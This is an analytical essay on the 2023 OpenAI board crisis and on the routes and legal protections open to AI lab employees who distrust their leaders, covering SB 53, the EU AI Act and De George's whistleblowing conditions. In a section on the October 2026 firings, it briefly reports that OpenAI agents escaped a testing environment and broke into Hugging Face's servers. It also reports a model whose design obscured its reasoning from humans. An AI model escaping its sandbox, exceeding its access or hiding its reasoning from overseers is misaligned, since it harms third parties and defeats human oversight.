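The board depended heavily on Murati. She had supplied most of the memo's screenshots, and employees would look to her, as interim chief executive, for an explanation. Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" after the dismissal and "totally uninterested" in telling her team that she had influenced it. In Toner's view, Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise that her own stance would help decide the outcome.

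Murati continued to distance herself from the decision, denying a New York Times report that she had complained to the board about Altman (Fortune, 2024). Her denial is hard to reconcile with Toner's testimony that Murati's conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision.

Murati has a reasonable defence, though. She had complained about Altman's management but wanted him to stay. Someone who reports a problem with her boss has not agreed to help fire him, let alone to replace him and defend the decision in public. According to Toner, Murati told the directors that she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati had to help legitimise it herself. Each side was relying on the other to persuade the staff, and they should have settled this before the announcement.

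Sutskever's reversal was different because he had wanted the board to dismiss Altman and had delivered the news himself. At trial he called his change of position a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he said, Observer reports. He did not say he had stopped believing what he wrote in the memo.

Sutskever's signature made the three independent directors' position much harder to defend, though they still outnumbered him on the board. Employees reading the letter on Monday could see that it was signed by both the chief scientist who had voted for the dismissal and the executive the board had chosen to lead the company. Few employees knew the evidence, and the two people best placed to vouch for it were asking the board to resign. This explains more of the collapse than the wording of the announcement does.

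### Money and loyalty

Employees also had a financial interest in Altman's return. Robison put OpenAI's value at about $29 billion, and staff who held shares stood to lose money if the company fell apart. Fortune (2023) said they faced a "stark choice" between "profits and purpose".

There is little direct evidence of how much this mattered. In the published parts of their letter, the employees complained about the board's competence and its treatment of the mission, and did not mention their shares. But people rarely cite their own finances in a letter like this.

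The more than 700 employees who signed were united against the board's decision, but they didn't necessarily all trust Altman. Some admired him, and some wanted to protect their shares. Others may have thought that the company was finished unless the board gave way. As more people signed, staying behind became less attractive even for someone who agreed with the board, since few colleagues would be left to work with. Microsoft made the threat to leave believable by offering everyone a job.

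### Would OpenAI have fallen apart?

Murati gave her clearest account of the crisis on 4 June 2026, at a Bloomberg technology conference in San Francisco. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, she said that she acted quickly once she realised the decision could be catastrophic, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* quotes her as saying it would have "imploded".

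Murati has an obvious interest in this version of events, and she helped create the danger she described by leading the employees' threat to leave. But her messages from the time suggest that she really did fear a collapse. On Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not "lose researchers to Demis [Hassabis of Google DeepMind] or Elon [Musk]". By then, so many employees were ready to leave that a collapse was a serious possibility.

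Whether the directors should have accepted that risk depends on what they thought OpenAI was for. Toner's remark made some sense, because a board that answers to a nonprofit's mission might have to let the company fail if its work had become dangerous. Murati told Altman that the directors did not care "if everyone quits" and just did not want him in charge of artificial general intelligence. But Microsoft's offer weakened the case for holding out. If the board had refused to resign, Altman and most of the researchers could have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority over them. The directors would have lost the company without achieving their aim in dismissing Altman.

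Murati later said she would have pushed for more information, a better transition plan and more transparency. She avoided a question about whether she still trusts Altman, and said she was more worried about the lack of structural checks on AI companies than about any one leader's character. Sutskever was more direct, testifying at trial that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence. So he still believed the board had a reason to act, even though he had helped to reverse its decision.

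## What can a lab employee who distrusts the leadership do?

Unlike almost all AI lab employees, Sutskever had a vote on the board and fellow directors who asked for his evidence. An ordinary engineer has to find someone with authority who is willing to listen, and she may lose her job before anyone checks her claims.

### The routes, from the leader to the press

Asking the leader in person is the quickest way to clear up a misunderstanding. It also gets the leader's own version of events, which the memo lacked. But if the leader is deceiving people, asking warns him, and he may control the employee's pay and her access to other witnesses. It is safer to ask about one decision than to accuse him of bad character.

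A manager or a company lawyer can often check a claim directly, as Jason Kwon did when Murati asked him about the safety review. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) requires managers to pass concerns on to the right team. But a manager may report to the person accused, and a company lawyer works for the company, which decides whether what the employee tells the lawyer stays confidential.

Some labs also have a formal internal channel. OpenAI's compliance team runs the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline introduced in April 2024. When someone reports misconduct, the team checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator who interviews people and gathers documents, and normally gives an update within 30 days. When someone raises a safety concern, the team reviews whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It can refer the concern to senior leaders, the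 internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. An employee who wants someone to establish whether a leader lied about safety therefore has reason to report misconduct as well as a safety concern.

OpenAI's policy could still exclude her complaint. It doesn't count "purely interpersonal issues" as misconduct unless they involve a breach of policy or law, and this might rule out a complaint that the chief executive pits colleagues against each other. Investigators also take their findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome, and OpenAI does not explain who that is when the accused is the chief executive. Even so, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates the policy as the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI campaigns for labs to publish such policies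 and had advised OpenAI on the earlier version.

The board is the only body inside the company that can investigate or dismiss the chief executive, but OpenAI does not list directors among the people staff can bring a report to. A complaint therefore normally reaches them only if the compliance team passes it on. Writing to directors directly can put an employee's job at risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom The Decoder describes as an ally of Sutskever, shared a memo about weak security with directors before OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The official reason was that he had leaked a brainstorming document by showing it to outside researchers. But by his account, as related in Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, the company told him that the security memo was why he got "a firing and not a warning".

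OpenAI's staff may take concerns to a regulator, which has powers that colleagues lack, without telling the company first. This was less clear in 2024, when whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could penalise employees for doing so, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports. The main limit now is that regulators enforce laws, and most of the conduct that makes a leader untrustworthy is legal.

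The press can apply pressure when nobody else will. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. The company backed down after media coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". According to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, they asked labs not to punish staff who disclose confidential information as a last resort, after other methods have failed. Publicity also works poorly without details. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a journalist sympathetic to such warnings admitted that the AI safety argument had "begun to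 feel a bit tedious".

### What the law protects

An employee's legal protection depends on her job, what she reports and whom she tells.

| Rule | Who can use it | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (Labor Code 1107.1) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | In force since January 2026 |
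| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees under California law | A breach of any law, including SB 53 | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | AI employees, and contractors in one version | A "substantial and specific" danger, or a breach of law | Still a proposal on 20 August 2026 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, through the AI Act | Employees, former employees, contractors and others | A breach of the AI Act | Applies from 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable |
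| OpenAI's own policy | Everyone who works for OpenAI, including contractors | Misconduct, or any good-faith safety concern | Company policy since January 2026 |

SB 53 has the most detailed rules for AI labs. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that "covered" employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Courts may have to decide whether this means a large share of a lab's staff, including everyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

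The danger must also be a "catastrophic risk", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's control. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* does not count a fall in the company's share value as damage.

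A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals such a danger or a breach of the transparency rules. According to the text on FindLaw, she can report it to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside safety researchers.

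Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. They must give an employee who files a report monthly updates, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person, but the other directors still receive it. This exception would have only partly addressed Sutskever's worry about telling Altman, because the statute removes the duty to inform the accused but doesn't forbid anyone from informing him.

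An employer can easily give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for committing sexual discrimination, which she denies. Under SB 53, employees who sue need only show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. Employees can recover their legal fees and ask for an injunction. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

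### Is "the chief executive lies to colleagues" a protected disclosure?

Whistleblower laws would almost certainly not protect an employee who reported only that a leader had lied to colleagues. Such lying is usually legal and is not a catastrophic danger, so neither California provision would apply. The proposed federal Act would not help unless the lies created a substantial and specific danger. A dishonest remark in a meeting is also not in itself a breach of the EU's AI Act.

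The answer changes if the lie conceals a breach of the law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about such risks. Suppose a company's framework requires a review, and the chief executive falsely tells staff that lawyers have waived it. If the company then skips the review, any employee may report the breach to the authorities, and the false statement is evidence of how it happened. Lying to investors could also break securities law.

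The GPT-4 Turbo episode would be a weak case even under today's rules, because the model did get its safety review. The memo's sections on rival executives would be weaker still. An employee with a similar complaint would therefore do better to lead with a missed review and use the leader's dishonesty to explain it.

Congress may widen the law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. Under the proposed rules, employees could report dangers well below SB 53's threshold, inside or outside the company, and employers could not force them into private arbitration.

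Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. As OpenAI explains in the European appendix to its policy, the Directive can also protect someone who goes to the press. She must either have already reported the problem without getting appropriate action, or reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that involving the authorities would lead to retaliation or the loss of evidence.

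### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be to tell a dispute about safety from one about confidentiality. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Two of the fired researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on the investigation, Korbak as METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The third, Jasmine Wang, co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

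Then, on 1 September, The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for humans to see. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes what followed. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on the messaging app Signal. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the team reportedly found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI fired all three researchers on 1 October.

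OpenAI says it fired the safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that an investigation found they had "violated clear policies". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. OpenAI also insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

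The researchers replied on 8 October in a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied being the source for The Information and said they had not gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and he tried to follow them.
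- Wang said the reason she got was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning visible to humans. He said he had coordinated this with directors and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

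The researchers also mentioned rumours inside OpenAI, including "allegations about a shared board-level memo". They wrote that nobody had raised this with them and that they believed it rested on a mistaken assumption. They did not explain what the memo was, and OpenAI's public statements do not mention it. If the rumour influenced the decision, OpenAI made the same mistake as Sutskever by relying on an accusation without putting it to the accused.

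Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three or that they dealt with outside safety experts. The accounts of phone checks and disappearing messages come from press reports. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers shared confidential information and whether the rules were clear. OpenAI has not published the messages or named the rules it believes each person broke, so outsiders cannot judge its case. The researchers' good intentions don't prove that they followed the rules, since someone can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety.

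Twenty House Democrats sent Altman a letter dated 29 October, asking him to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that new models were poorly monitored. The executives answered that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time.

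SB 53 might not protect the three researchers even if everything in their letter is true. The statute does not name METR or Greenblatt as recipients of protected reports, and the researchers do not describe their outside work as a report of a danger or a legal breach. An employee who talks to a trusted safety organisation may not have the same protection as one who talks to the Attorney General.

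### De George's conditions

Even where the law allows someone to report, she still has to decide whether she should. The philosopher Richard De George proposed a well-known test in the early 1980s, partly in response to the Ford Pinto, a car with a fuel tank that could catch fire in a crash. He considered it permissible for an employee to go public when three conditions hold:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
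2. She has reported the danger to her immediate superior and explained her moral concern.
3. If the superior did nothing effective, she has exhausted the internal procedures, going as far as the board if necessary and possible.

An employee becomes obliged to go public if she also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change and is worth the risk.

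A complaint about a leader's honesty often fails the first condition, harm to the public, because a lie may hurt only colleagues. The employee has to connect the lie to public harm, such as the release of a dangerous model without a review. The second condition, telling her superior, is awkward when he is the suspected liar, because she could lose the evidence by telling him. De George wanted the company to have a chance to fix the problem before it suffered public damage, and she can give it that chance by going to someone else with authority.

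De George wrote these conditions for going public, so they are too strict for an internal complaint. An employee who asks the compliance team to check a doubtful statement does not need proof of serious harm, and she does little damage if she is wrong. Sutskever's memo was also internal. It went to the directors, who are the final step in De George's third condition, so he did not need to justify it as public whistleblowing. But he was asking them to dismiss the chief executive, which calls for evidence closer to De George's higher standard, and the unchecked claims about Y Combinator and Stripe did not meet that standard.

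### A worked example: the waived review

Suppose the chief executive tells an engineer in a meeting that the legal department has waived the safety review of a new model, and she doubts it.

An employee who distrusts a leader should write down his words the same day, with the time, the place and the names of anyone else who heard them. A day later she may remember her interpretation better than the statement, and "legal has waived the review" is a different claim from "legal thinks we may not need one". She shouldn't secretly record him, because California generally forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent.

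Next, she should ask the lawyer who supposedly gave the waiver, in writing and without accusing anyone: "Did your team decide this model doesn't need a review? If so, which rule applies?" She should ask the people who run the review the same thing. They may confirm the waiver, in which case she can stop. If they deny it, she has a dated reply from someone with direct knowledge that contradicts the claim. She can then ask the chief executive whether she misunderstood him. If she has reason to fear that he would punish her or interfere with the evidence, she can leave that question to an investigator, but somebody has to ask him before anyone concludes that he lied.

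She should label each fact by how she knows it. Secondhand claims can be worth investigating, as Sutskever and the hotline research both suggest, and labels let her include them without making the evidence look stronger than it is:

| What she writes | How she knows | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive said that legal had waived the review | Firsthand: she heard it | Others at the meeting |
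| The lawyer wrote that nobody had asked for a waiver | Firsthand: she received the message | The lawyer |
| A colleague said that this had happened with an earlier model | Secondhand | The colleague, and the review records |
| The chief executive meant to mislead her | Her own inference | Nobody yet |

She should leave the documents where they are. She can note their titles, dates and locations so that an investigator can find them, but she shouldn't forward them to a personal account or photograph them. OpenAI treats taking documents outside its IT system as misconduct "unless protected by law", and prohibits unapproved communication channels. Breaking such a rule could give the company the independent reason for dismissal it would need to defeat a claim under SB 53. Disappearing messages are a particularly bad idea, because they destroy her evidence and make an innocent conversation look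 suspicious.

An employee should see an independent lawyer before she copies any document, contacts anyone outside the company or files a report that names the chief executive. The lawyer can tell her whether the law covers her, whom she can report to with its protection and what she may lawfully keep. This is worth doing early because she could lose access to everything at once. Korbak said that a security guard took his badge and walked him out after the meeting where OpenAI fired him. If the company asks to search her personal phone or wants her to sign an agreement, she should call the lawyer before answering.

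An employee who reports a concern internally should identify the commitment she thinks the company has broken, such as a paragraph of its published safety framework, and explain why she thinks so. She can use SB 53's anonymous channel if she is acting in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. Even an anonymous report may soon reveal who she is if it describes a meeting that only four people attended.

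Finally, she should ask for the matter to go to the board's safety committee. She should ask the directors to preserve the relevant messages, obtain the review records and delay the model's release until they know whether the review took place. She should also ask that someone who doesn't report to the chief executive interview the lawyer and the other witnesses, then put the evidence to the chief executive and record his answer. She should ask that he not receive her report until he is questioned, and that the committee reply by a set date.

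She should ask the directors to check a record rather than fire him, because even directors who trust him can agree to that. In 2023 the board dismissed Altman without a full inquiry and then struggled to defend its decision. If the committee doesn't reply and the company releases the model without a required review, she and her lawyer can use the same evidence to report a breach of SB 53 to the Attorney General.
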